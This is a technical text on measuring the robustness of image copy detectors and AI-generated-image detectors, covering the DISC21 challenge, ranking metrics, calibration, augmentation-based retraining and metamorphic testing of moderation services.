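The flooded street photograph had been captioned, screenshotted and repeatedly compressed by the time it reached its last service. A model can handle each of these changes alone and still fail when they are combined, so a test also needs chains of augmentations applied one after another to the same item. The best-documented public example is DISC21, the dataset that Douze and colleagues built for the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge.

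### How the organisers built DISC21

DISC21 has 1 million reference images. Most are openly licensed photographs without identifiable people, and about 5% are faces from Deepfake Detection Challenge videos. The organisers swapped the faces in around half of these before making the copies, so that entrants couldn't find the originals with face recognition.

In each of the contest's two phases, entrants received 50,000 query images. Of these, 10,000 were edited copies of reference images and 40,000 were distractors with no original in the reference set. The organisers edited the distractors too, so a system could not dismiss them for looking unedited, as entrants in the 2023 video contest did.

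In the final phase, a program using AugLy altered 5,960 of the matching queries, and 11 human editors altered the other 4,040. The program picked changes and settings at random, with at most one change from each class, such as geometric changes or overlays.

The organisers tuned the difficulty to keep the baselines at 10–40%. The best baseline reached 37%, but the leading entries passed 90% in the development phase. For the final phase, the organisers made long chains of changes more common and used harsher settings, such as a maximum blur radius of 15 instead of 10. As planned from the start, they also added changes that entrants had not seen, including stripes, random noise, vertical flips, and pictures that editors had printed or displayed and then photographed. Because the organisers did all of this at once, a lower score in the final phase doesn't show how much of the drop came from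 the unfamiliar changes.

The two papers on the contest give different lengths for the chains. Douze and colleagues give one to four changes in the development phase and one to five in the final phase. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, give two to six, but they also count 132 queries with a single change. The two teams may have counted steps differently. To avoid this problem, a tester should publish the number of items at each chain length and say whether saving the file as a JPEG counts as a step.

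### One ranking for all queries

A copy detector returns pairs of images, each consisting of a query and a reference, with a confidence score. To compute micro average precision (µAP), the tester puts the pairs from all queries into one list, with the most confident first, and calculates

µAP = Σ *p*(*i*) Δ*r*(*i*),

where *p*(*i*) is the precision among the first *i* pairs and Δ*r*(*i*) is the increase in recall at pair *i*. Suppose a test contains three copies, and the four most confident pairs are right, right, wrong and right. The precision at the three correct pairs is 1, 1 and 3/4, and each pair adds a third to recall, so µAP is about 0.92. If the wrong pair had been at the top of the list, the three precisions would have been 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and µAP would have been 0.64.

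Mean average precision (mAP) is calculated for each query separately and then averaged. Distractor queries don't count, because they have no correct match to rank. A detector can get a perfect mAP even if it scores some wrong pairs higher than some right ones, as long as every copy ranks its own original first. That would be a serious fault on a platform that uses one threshold for all uploads.

*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its best model had a µAP of 69.0% on DISC21 without the distractor queries and 55.9% with them.

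Much of this loss comes from pictures that resemble thousands of others, such as a plain sky or a screenshot of a popular app. A similarity of 0.8 means less for these pictures than for an unusual one. Score normalisation corrects for this by subtracting the query's similarity to an image that is known not to match:

*ŝ*(*q*, *r*) = *s*(*q*, *r*) − *β* *s*(*q*, *t*ₙ)

Here *s*(*q*, *r*) is the similarity between query *q* and reference *r*, *t*ₙ is the *n*-th most similar image to the query in a separate training set, and *β* sets the size of the correction. With *β* = 1, a screenshot that has a similarity of 0.80 to a reference and 0.70 to the training image gets a new score of 0.10. A street photograph with similarities of 0.60 and 0.20 gets 0.40, so it now ranks above the screenshot.

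Score normalisation raised one of the organisers' baselines from 16.5% to 36.4%. For the best model in *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning*, it raised recall at 90% precision from 28.6% to 57.1%. A tester comparing two copy detectors should therefore normalise the scores of both or neither.

### Why precision falls as the collection grows

Precision measured on 1 million references is much higher than it would be on a large platform. Douze and colleagues give the example of a detector with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.8. It finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and returns 1,500 false matches. If the reference set grows tenfold without adding any more originals of these queries, the detector still finds 6,000 copies at the same threshold, but each query now has ten times as many chances of a false match. Precision becomes

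6,000 / (6,000 + 10 × 1,500) ≈ 0.29.

With 1 billion references, it would be about 0.4%. Operators of large systems therefore act only on very confident matches and accept missing many copies.

Precision also depends on the share of copies among the queries. That share is 20% in DISC21, but suppose that only 1% of a platform's uploads are copies. Out of 50,000 uploads, the same detector would find 300 of the 500 copies. If false matches are equally common for all queries, it would still return about 1,500, so its precision would be 17% even with the original 1 million references.

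These calculations assume that recall stays the same, which is optimistic. A system with billions of references can't compare every upload with all of them, so it sorts the references into groups of similar images and searches only the nearest groups. A strong edit can move a copy into a different group from its original, and the system then never compares the two. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) reports that a deliberately crude index limited recall to about 13%, however low the threshold. A realistic index would lose far fewer copies, but testers should still run the test with the index that the platform will use.

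### What each added change costs

Papakipos and colleagues grouped the automatically altered queries by number of changes and computed the mAP for each group. Each additional change lowered the score by more than the previous one. The gap between the leading systems also grew, from less than 0.05 on queries with few changes to more than 0.2 on queries with many.

A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. Suppose a copy's similarity to its original starts at 1 and falls by 0.15 with each change. Suppose also that the similarity of the best wrong match is normally distributed across queries, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

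| Number of changes | Similarity to the original | Queries where a wrong match ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | Almost none |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 50% |

Each change lowers the similarity by the same amount, but the fourth causes far more failures than the first three together. A model could therefore pass almost every test that applies only one change at a time and still fail on half of heavily edited uploads.

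Every query with five changes in the contest included a perturbation designed to mislead neural networks, so the drop from four changes to five may reflect this perturbation as well as the larger number of changes.

### The penalty model

The organisers also wanted to know how much harm each kind of change did. They could not use the single-change queries for this, because 132 queries spread over 31 kinds of change leave only about four of each. Instead, they fitted a simple model to each system's results:

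AP = 1 − Σ *P*

AP is the average precision for one query. Since each query has only one correct match, AP equals 1 divided by the rank of that match. The sum covers all the changes in the query's chain, and each of the 31 changes has one fixed penalty *P*. A least-squares fit finds the penalties that best predict the observed results. For example, if inserting a picture into another has a penalty of 0.25, a crop 0.10 and a blur 0.05, the model predicts an AP of 0.60 for a query with all three.

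Papakipos and colleagues call the model very rough. In this example, blur lowers AP by 0.05 whether the picture is otherwise intact or is already a small fragment in the corner of another photograph. An additive model therefore can't account for the organisers' finding that each added change lowers AP more than the one before. It can also predict impossible results, since five penalties of 0.25 would give an AP of −0.25. Because each change has a single penalty, a crop that removes a tenth of the picture gets the same penalty as one that removes nine tenths.

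One change, "clip", seemed to make pictures easier to find. Papakipos and colleagues suggest that many systems work better when pictures are cropped more tightly than the systems' default. That is possible, but a model that ignores interactions between changes could also produce a misleading result like this. The penalties are most useful as a rough ranking of the changes.

A logistic model would be better for a similar analysis. It adds up the changes' effects on the log-odds of finding the original, so the same change can lower the probability of finding it slightly in an easy chain and a lot in a harder one. Its predicted probabilities also always stay between 0 and 1.

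To measure how captioning and cropping interact, the tester can make four versions of each picture: unaltered, captioned, cropped, and captioned then cropped. Suppose accuracy falls by 3 points with the caption, 4 with the crop and 15 with both. The separate losses add up to 7 points, so the interaction accounts for the other 8. The tester has to apply the changes in the same order every time, because a crop made after captioning may cut off the caption.

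### Which changes were hardest

Inserting the source picture into an unrelated one was generally the hardest change, and strong crops were also difficult. Most geometric changes did little harm. Exceptions included vertical flips for the VisionForce team and rotations for two others, probably because these teams had not included those changes in training.

Insertion was especially hard in the contest's descriptor track, where a system had to summarise each image in at most 256 numbers. If the source covers a tenth of the new picture, most of that summary describes the background. In the matching track, systems could use any method to compare images. VisionForce, which won this track, also searched separate regions of each picture, including regions a trained detector had identified as pasted images.

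This helped VisionForce recover copies with very little of the original visible. When a crop left 6–12% of the original's area, the system found the source about half the time. When the source was pasted into another picture and covered less than 20% of that picture, the system found it about 80% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a crop deletes part of the scene and pasting may only shrink it.

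Every submission was worse at matching copies of face images than other copies. This is partly because many false matches were between pictures of the same face or object from slightly different angles, and such pairs are more common among the face images, which come from videos. Similar pairs would be common on a platform where ten people post photos of the same flooded street.

### Perturbations aimed at a model

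For the final phase, Douze and colleagues also made small pixel changes intended to mislead the entrants' neural networks. They did not know which networks the entrants would use, so they guessed. For a source image *x* and a guessed network *f*, they searched for an altered image *y* that minimised

*w*‖*x* − *y*‖² − (1 − *w*)‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*T*(*y*))‖².

The first term keeps the two images similar, and the second pushes the network's descriptions of them apart. The weight *w* was ½. *T* is a random edit that changed at every step of the search to make the perturbation more likely to survive the rest of the chain.

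In the organisers' trials, the result depended heavily on whether the guess was right. The table shows µAP on development queries that had a match, with perturbations only a trained eye would notice.

| Copy detector | No perturbation | Aimed at ResNet-50 | Aimed at SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multigrain, based on ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 32.9% | 44.7% |
| SSCD, a purpose-built copy detector | 81.2% | 80.2% | 71.9% |

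In the contest, the perturbations did little harm compared with other changes. Papakipos and colleagues suggest that the perturbations didn't target the exact networks in use, or that combining several networks protected the entries. The penalty model probably doesn't understate the harm. All the five-change queries contained a perturbation, so the perturbation's estimated penalty would tend to include some of the extra loss in long chains.

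Some entries were still vulnerable. The MMCF team's entry had an mAP of 0.446 on queries with perturbations aimed at a network called DINO, compared with 0.696 on those aimed at VGG16. Each figure is based on about 175 queries, so such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The contest therefore shows that perturbations based on a guess about the platform's model usually did little, but an evader with a copy of the model could do much more damage.

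### Manual and automatic edits

The manual edits were generally easier to match than the automatic ones, although the organisers had told the editors to make them very difficult. But the organisers had made the automatic chains longer for the final phase, and each editor was supposed to spend only about three minutes on a picture, so the result doesn't mean that edits made by people are easier in general.

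The difficulty of the edits also varied a lot between editors. One made much harder edits than another, who had not used the strong geometric overlays that cause most trouble. Only 11 editors made the 4,040 images, so the average depends heavily on who took part. A tester who commissions manual edits should therefore record who made each one and report results by editor.

Manual edits are also harder to analyse. The organisers had a precise record of every automatic change, so they used only the automatic queries to study individual changes. Unlike a program, which can repeat a chain of changes with one setting altered, an editor can't repeat a session exactly. Fernandez and colleagues made their own queries from DISC21's pictures for this reason. They write that most of DISC21's edits were manual, but by the organisers' count only about 40% were.

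### Biases that the organisers list

Douze and colleagues list four ways in which DISC21 differs from real traffic:

- **Text and faces.** Both are common on social media, but the organisers designed the test so that text or face recognition would give little advantage.
- **One copy per picture.** Each source picture appears in only one altered version, whereas some pictures on a platform go viral. This keeps a few popular pictures from dominating the score.
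- **Clean references.** The reference images are unaltered. That is realistic when a copyright holder supplies the original, but a moderator's first example of a harmful picture may already be a screenshot.
- **Strong changes.** The edits are harder than most of those in production, which favours complex and expensive systems. The organisers' reasoning is that developers can start with a very accurate method and then simplify it.

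DISC21 is easier than much real moderation because its reference images are clean, but its strong edits also make it harder. A model could therefore perform better or worse on a platform than it does on DISC21.

### How current copy detectors score

The best published scores on the final queries are only slightly higher than in 2021. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CopyNCE. The program that makes its training pairs tracks where each pixel of the original ends up, so the model can learn which small patches of the two images correspond.

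Their headline scores are 88.7% for matching and 72.6% for descriptors, but these come from the easier development queries. The table shows results on the final queries. "Extra training" means the system was also trained on development queries with known answers, which the rules allowed.

| Track | System | µAP | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | CopyNCE, extra training | 85.6% | 80.0% |
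| Matching | CopyNCE | 84.6% | 78.2% |
| Matching | VisionForce, first in 2021 | 83.3% | 73.1% |
| Matching | Separate, second in 2021 | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| Descriptor | CopyNCE, extra training | 65.8% | 61.0% |
| Descriptor | lyakaap, extra training, 2021 | 63.5% | 55.4% |
| Descriptor | CopyNCE | 60.9% | 56.7% |

lyakaap had the best 2021 descriptor entry with a published method. Another team, TitanShield, scored higher but did not publish its method.

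VisionForce beat Separate, the second-placed system, by 0.4 points on µAP, but its recall at 90% precision was 6 points lower. Papakipos and colleagues suspect that VisionForce's score normalisation was worse. A platform that needs high precision would have been better off with Separate, so a tester should report both µAP and recall at the precision the platform needs.

The larger improvement since 2021 may be in efficiency. VisionForce combined up to 33 networks and needed about 900 gigabytes to store its descriptions of the reference images, compared with about 1 gigabyte for a descriptor-track system. On the development queries, Lu and colleagues matched VisionForce's score with one small network that compared several crops of each image.

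Scores can be quite different on other pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested copy detectors on product photographs, with thresholds that allowed one false match in 10 million comparisons. Detectors trained on DISC21's images found up to 75.5% of the altered copies, while DINOv2, a general-purpose model, found 65.0%. Most false matches came from near-copies in the product catalogue.

Similar-looking pictures are also a problem for CopyNCE. Lu and colleagues tested it on NDEC, a version of DISC21 with added pictures that resemble a reference but aren't copies of it. Its µAP was 72.5%, well above that of earlier systems, but at 90% precision it found only 36.8% of the copies.

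## Measuring the loss, and allowing for what the model was trained on

The basic measure of robustness is the difference between a model's score on a set of items and its score on altered copies of them. This difference is quick to calculate but easy to misread. A detector's result also depends on its threshold, and any model's result depends on whether it trained on similar edits.

### Comparing each item with its altered copy

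Suppose a classifier labels 225 of 250 photographs correctly. The tester adds a caption to each photograph and runs the classifier again.

| | Right with the caption | Wrong with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 195 | 30 |
| Wrong on the original | 5 | 20 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The 30 newly wrong answers are the robustness failures, and they make up 13% of the 225 photographs that the classifier could handle unaltered. With *b* newly wrong answers, *c* newly right ones and *n* items, the change in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are

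(*c* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.96 √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*.

Here the change is −10 points, with an interval from about −14.5 to −5.5. If the tester had used 250 different photographs for the captioned set, the interval would have been about ±6.2 points instead of ±4.5, because some of the difference could then have come from one set being harder.

The formula is unreliable when only a few answers change, so McNemar's exact test works better there. If captions made no difference on balance, each of the 35 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would occur about once in 45,000 tests.

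For word error rates, AUC and other measures that don't score each item as right or wrong, the tester can use the bootstrap. A program draws 250 photographs at random from the 250, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program should draw originals rather than individual files, because twenty altered copies of each photograph make 5,000 files but still come from only 250 photographs.

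Each change needs a separate result at each strength. In *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) make an altered copy of the whole test set for every change at every strength. They criticise the Deepfake Detection Challenge for altering only part of its test set, at one strength per change, which makes it hard to tell how much each change affected a detector. XceptionNet, one of the detectors they tested, had an AUC of 99.56% on unaltered faces, 76.77% at JPEG quality 95, 56.00% at quality 60 and 54.20% at quality 30. About half of the drop between unaltered faces and quality 30 had already occurred at quality 95, where compression is barely visible.

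### Twenty changes on 250 images

A tester who tries enough harmless changes will find one that looks harmful. Suppose that none of twenty changes lowers accuracy on average, but each flips 12 of the 250 answers between right and wrong at random. A split of 10 to 2 or more uneven has a probability of 3.9%, so it passes the usual 5% significance test. If the twenty results were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one such split. The tester might then report that mirroring lowers the model's accuracy by 3.2 points, when a second set of photographs would show no loss.

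The simplest protection is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty changes, a result then counts only if its probability under the "no effect" assumption is below 0.25%. The 30-to-5 split passes easily, but the 10-to-2 split doesn't. This correction also works when the tests use the same photographs.

250 images are already too few to detect small losses, and the stricter rule makes detecting them even harder. If a change makes 10 answers newly wrong and 5 newly right, accuracy falls by 2 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. If the same proportions of answers changed in a larger set, the tester would need about 2,300 images to measure the loss to within one point. As a compromise, the tester can run all twenty changes on a small set, then repeat the worst few on a larger set of new images. The report should include only the results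 from the larger set, because the worst of twenty noisy results will usually exaggerate the loss.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

A platform usually applies one threshold to all uploads because it doesn't know which ones are screenshots. The tester should therefore choose the threshold on clean validation images, separate from the test images, and keep it fixed when scoring the altered copies. Choosing a new threshold for each type of edit would measure how well the detector could perform if the platform knew how every file had been edited.

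A common choice is the threshold that 1% of real photographs exceed. With 1,000 real validation images, only ten exceed it, so the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it may not change when the scores shift. Suppose real images score between 0.05 and 0.30 and generated ones between 0.60 and 0.90. If recompression halves every score, the generated images score between 0.30 and 0.45. They still rank above all the real ones, so the AUC stays at 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses all of them.

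Even without added edits, existing detectors can also rank images well but classify them poorly. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying the detection of AI-generated images, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on the "Expert" images but found only 12% of the generated ones at a threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all images, real or generated, below that threshold. EFFORT wrongly flagged 52–59% of real images as generated. DMID had the best AUC but came fifth on F1, which depends on the threshold.

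False positives and false negatives need separate figures as well. Suppose two edits each lower accuracy by 10 points on a test set that is half real and half generated. The first makes the detector flag another 20% of real photographs, and the second makes it miss another 20% of generated ones. If 1% of a platform's 100,000 daily uploads are generated, applying the first edit to every upload would cause 19,800 extra false positives a day, while applying the second would cause 200 extra false negatives.

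### Which way the scores move

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, measure the shift directly. If *C*(*x*) is the detector's score for image *x*, from 0 for real to 1 for generated, and *T* is the change, the score shift is

Δ(*x*) = *C*(*T*(*x*)) − *C*(*x*).

They average the change in the detector's score separately over real and generated images. If both averages are near zero, the detector is stable. If scores for real images rise and scores for generated ones fall by about the same amount, the edit has probably removed evidence, and the detector is less certain about both classes. If both scores move in the same direction, the detector treats the edit itself as a sign of one class.

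To check this, they trained three versions of one detector. Under JPEG compression, the output of the version trained on compressed real images and uncompressed generated ones moved towards "real", by an average of 0.49 for real images and 0.57 for generated ones. The output of the version trained the other way round moved towards "generated", by 0.62 for real images and 0.25 for generated ones. The third version, which saw random compression on both classes, hardly changed. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and reports accuracy, gave very similar results for the first two versions, although they made opposite mistakes.

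On one of the two pairs of datasets, compression raised the average accuracy and AUC of the published detector AIDE, even though its scores drifted towards "real". The AUC can rise despite this drift if scores fall further for real images than for generated ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that compression helps AIDE, and would not expect compression to make it miss generated images.

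The average shift can be zero if rises and falls in the scores cancel out, so the tester should also look at the spread. The average also depends on the scores before the edit. Suppose a detector gives real images 0.02 and generated ones 0.60, and strong blur moves every score to 0.50. The shifts are +0.48 and −0.10, which looks like a bias towards "generated", but the blur has only removed the evidence the detector used.

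A format difference between the two classes, like the one in GenImage, can also inflate the clean score, which makes the measured loss too large. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection where the JPEG step sizes in the file header were enough to separate the real and generated images that the researchers checked, so it is unclear how much of one detector's AUC of 0.9961 came from traces of generation. Checking the headers takes a few minutes and should be done before calculating any loss.

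### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 are generated. This matters when moderators use the scores to decide what to review first. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) defines as the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Suppose a detector scores 100 screenshots at about 0.9, of which 60 are generated, and 300 at about 0.2, of which 90 are generated. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, and their average, weighted by the number of screenshots, is 0.15. The error depends on the share of generated images in the test, so a detector that is calibrated on a test set where half the images are generated will be badly calibrated on traffic where 1% are.

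Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, correct existing detectors by subtracting a constant from each image's logit, the logarithm of the odds that the image is generated. They choose the constant using about 100 images from the test data. This has the same effect as moving the threshold, and can't change the ranking within a set of images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over images from 16 generators.

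| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG quality 90 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 70.8 | 63.2 | 7.7 |
| CNNSpot, corrected | 78.2 | 77.4 | 0.8 |
| UnivFD | 78.4 | 71.7 | 6.8 |
| UnivFD, corrected | 86.4 | 80.8 | 5.6 |

Correcting the threshold raises both detectors' accuracy on compressed images a lot. With the corrected threshold, CNNSpot loses almost no accuracy to compression, so the evidence it uses was still there after compression. UnivFD's threshold was badly placed even for unaltered images, and most of its loss from compression remains after the correction.

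These corrected scores are useful for diagnosis but overstate what a platform would get, because a platform can't collect 100 labelled images for every possible history of a file. Yang and colleagues also offer a version that needs no labels. Its simplest form puts the threshold at the average logit, which is sensible when about half the images are generated. If 99% of uploads were real, that threshold would fall in the middle of the real photographs' scores. They add a weighting to make the method more robust, but a platform would have to test it on its own mix of real and generated images.

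Correcting for one condition can also worsen results under another. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* warns that a threshold tuned on one test condition does not carry over unchanged to the next. The main result should therefore use the fixed threshold, with the result at the best possible threshold reported beside it to show whether recalibration could help.

### Averages and worst cases

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over a set of changes, and contrasts it with accuracy under the worst small change tailored to the model. A test with social media edits needs to measure some kind of worst case as well as the average, because people trying to evade the model choose their edits.

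A model can have a good average score and still fail on one kind of change. Lu and Ebrahimi trained XceptionNet on the Celeb-DFv2 collection, and its AUC averaged 86.49% over all their image changes but was only 52.50%, close to guessing, under strong noise. Averaging over generators can also hide a difference, as it would have with the BigGAN images in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*.

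The lowest score for any single edit is a better guide to what an evader could do, but it can still understate the problem. A model that gets 90% of items right under each of five edits could get 90% right under all five if it fails on the same items each time, but only 50% if it fails on a different 10% under each edit. The tester should also report the share of items that the model gets right under every edit.

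### ImageNet-C's corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set, ImageNet-C, contains 15 changes, each at five strengths. Papers still quote its scores, which use an unusual scale. For each change, the corruption error divides the model's error rates by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE = Σ *E*ₛ(model) / Σ *E*ₛ(AlexNet)

Both sums run over the five strengths *s*. Averaging over the 15 changes gives the mean corruption error (mCE), which is 100% for AlexNet by definition and 76.7% for ResNet-50, a later network.

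Because mCE includes the errors a model makes on clean images, a generally better model will usually score better even if the changes hurt it more. The relative version subtracts the clean error *E*₀ from each error rate, both for the model and for AlexNet. This can reverse a comparison, as it does for JPEG compression, where ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet but compression increases its error more. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77% for this change, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives AlexNet's average error as 60.65%, so ResNet-50's error must have been about 46.7%. The clean errors were 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Compression therefore added 22.8 points to ResNet-50's error and 17.2 to AlexNet's, a relative corruption error of about 133%.

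Dividing by AlexNet's errors was meant to make easy and hard changes comparable, but it also gives easy ones more weight. AlexNet's error was 56% under brightness changes and 92% under impulse noise, so a one-point improvement under brightness changes counts over 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise. For a new test, clean accuracy and the paired loss in plain percentage points are easier to interpret.

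### When training changes resemble the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training a model on the changes used in the test, and ask researchers to state clearly whether they have done so. Even when those exact changes are excluded, training on similar ones can improve results. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on images made by overlaying several altered copies of each picture, then tested them on motion blur. No model had trained on blur, but those trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while training on colour changes brought no gain. Slightly shifted copies look much like blur when overlaid.

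They then measured the similarity between training and test changes. Each change gets a description *f*, the average difference it makes to a neural network's internal representation of a set of pictures. The distance between a training scheme and a test change *c* is

*d* = min ‖*f*(*a*) − *f̄*(*c*)‖,

where *a* ranges over 100,000 random samples from the scheme and *f̄*(*c*) is the average over versions of *c*. They use the nearest sample instead of the average one because a model can learn to handle a change that appears in only a small fraction of its training images. Over 512 training schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 test changes, though it was weak for brightness.

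If the gains come from similarity between the training and test changes, they should shrink on changes unlike those used in training. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new changes, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary model's error was about the same as on ImageNet-C. The table shows how many percentage points each training scheme cut from that model's error.

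| Training scheme | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar changes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of the picture, loses most of its benefit on the new set, which contains fewer noise-like changes. AugMix uses a broader mix of changes and keeps more than half of its gain. Several models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new set, so the new changes are probably not just harder.

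Models trained on pictures from the web pose a different problem, because nobody chose which alterations their training pictures would contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur and compression that ImageNet-C adds. They therefore made six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that are themselves pictures. The scores of nine models trained on web images varied more on these than on older test sets, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with about 10. The same search would presumably turn up plenty of memes and screenshots, so a tester can't assume that captions are new to such a model.

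Whether overlap is a problem depends on the claim. If a platform's users mostly add captions and the model trained on captions, its good score on captioned pictures is valid and useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle edits that nobody has thought of yet. Papakipos and Bitton conclude from their 250-image experiment that retraining on augmented data is an effective defence, but they didn't retrain a model, and the experiment could not have shown whether the benefit extends to new edits.

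### Training that helps on edited files and hurts on clean ones

Lu and Ebrahimi did retrain their detectors. They passed the training images through a chain that changes brightness or contrast, blurs the picture, adds noise and compresses it as a JPEG. One version, DAug, always used the chain. The other, SDAug, applied each of the four steps at a random strength, with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 30% and 70% respectively. The table shows XceptionNet's AUC in per cent.

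| Test images | Ordinary training | DAug | SDAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.56 | 89.51 | 98.44 |
| JPEG quality 30 | 54.20 | 89.00 | 96.12 |
| Strong noise | 50.36 | 88.22 | 91.71 |
| Neural compression, low quality | 50.10 | 86.16 | 82.74 |

With DAug, edits barely affected the detector's score, but its score on unaltered images fell by 10 points. A second table in the paper gives that score as 78.64%, so the drop may have been 21 points. With SDAug, the score on unaltered images fell by about one point. SDAug applies edits with probabilities that leave 5% of training images unaltered and many others only lightly changed, which probably explains why the detector still worked on unaltered images.

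Neither version trained on neural compression, but both improved greatly on it. Similarity may explain this too, since neural compression also removes fine detail. On edited videos, SDAug raised XceptionNet's AUC from 65.51% to 92.64% for greyscale and from 66.90% to 90.47% for a vintage filter. For vertical flips, which resemble nothing in the chain, the AUC rose from 57.36% to 57.65%.

Lu and Ebrahimi report only AUC. A detector retrained in this way could have the same AUC on clean images as before and still flag three times as many real images at its old threshold. A developer therefore has to reset the threshold after retraining before comparing error rates.

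### Retraining and retesting with families held back

Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting the changes themselves into training, validation and test sets, as is done with data. For social media edits, this means keeping whole families of edits out of training, because training on added captions also prepares a model for added emoji.

1. Split the original items into training, validation and test sets before altering anything, so that copies of one photograph never appear in two sets.
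2. Group the changes by what they do to the file. Blur, shrinking and strong compression all remove fine detail and belong together. Captions, emoji and stickers form another family, and flips and rotations a third. A mock screenshot shrinks the picture and adds an interface, so it should stay out of training if either of those families is held back.
3. Choose one family for validation and another for the final test. Train on the rest, and leave some training items unaltered.
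4. Train the same model design with and without the augmentations, for the same number of steps, at least three times each. Repeated runs of the same training can differ by a point or more, and the paired interval doesn't include that variation.
5. Set each model's threshold on clean validation items, at the same false-positive rate.
6. Use the validation family to choose between training schemes, then run the final test once. Report the paired difference between the old and new models on unaltered items, on the changes used in training, and on the held-back family.

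Suppose retraining raises accuracy by 20 points on compressed images, which were in the training data, and by 1 point (interval −1 to 3) on captioned images, which weren't. The developer has fixed a known weakness but has no good evidence of wider robustness. A gain of 8 points on captioned images would be much more encouraging. The developer should also decide in advance how large a loss on clean items is acceptable, since a two-point loss is easy to excuse after seeing a 20-point gain.

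If the developer changes the training because of the final result, the held-back family has become validation data, and the next final test needs a new family. The Image Similarity Challenge avoided this problem by revealing some edits only in the last phase. A company that retrains every few months will run out of new families, but it can rotate them by training several models that each leave out a different family. It should usually train the model it deploys on all the families, because holding one back to keep a test clean would leave a known weakness in place. The models from the rotation give a rough estimate of how the deployed model will handle the next edit that users invent.

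## Searching for failures systematically

A program can make hundreds of versions of one photograph by applying a few augmentations at different strengths. The tester then needs a way to judge the model's answers without labelling every version. They also have to choose which versions to test, because running the model on all of them for every item usually takes too much compute.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

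Metamorphic testing checks whether a program gives consistent outputs for related inputs. The tester states a relation that must hold, such as "the verdict stays the same after recompression", and any pair of outputs that breaks it is a violation. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) describes such a relation as one that the outputs of bug-free software would satisfy. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a 1998 report posted online much later, proposed using these relations to build new tests from tests that a program had apparently passed.

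For a label-preserving augmentation *t*, the relation is *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). It doesn't include the correct answer *y*(*x*), so a platform can run the test on a million unlabelled uploads. Other relations don't require equal outputs. If the tester cuts ten seconds from a recording, a speech recogniser should return the original transcript without the words spoken in those ten seconds.

Without labels, a metamorphic test can't detect errors the model already made on the unedited originals. Of the 250 captioned photographs in the previous section, the classifier got 30 wrong only after the caption was added, 5 right only after it was added, and 20 wrong both times. The test would report 35 violations, including the 5 improvements, and would miss the 20 photographs that were wrong both times. A model that called every picture "real" would pass. The tester should therefore label at least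 a random sample of the originals.

### Moderation services tested with rules from real messages

Three related studies ran metamorphic tests on commercial moderation services. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested moderation of text, *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested moderation of pictures of text, such as screenshots, and *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation of recordings. Each team searched real users' material for items altered to get past a filter, then turned the kinds of alteration into rules.

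| | Text | Pictures of text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful and deliberately altered | 121 | 240 | Not stated separately |
| Rules | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| Commercial services | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Average share of altered items missed, by service | 18–56% | 41–62% | 17–51% |

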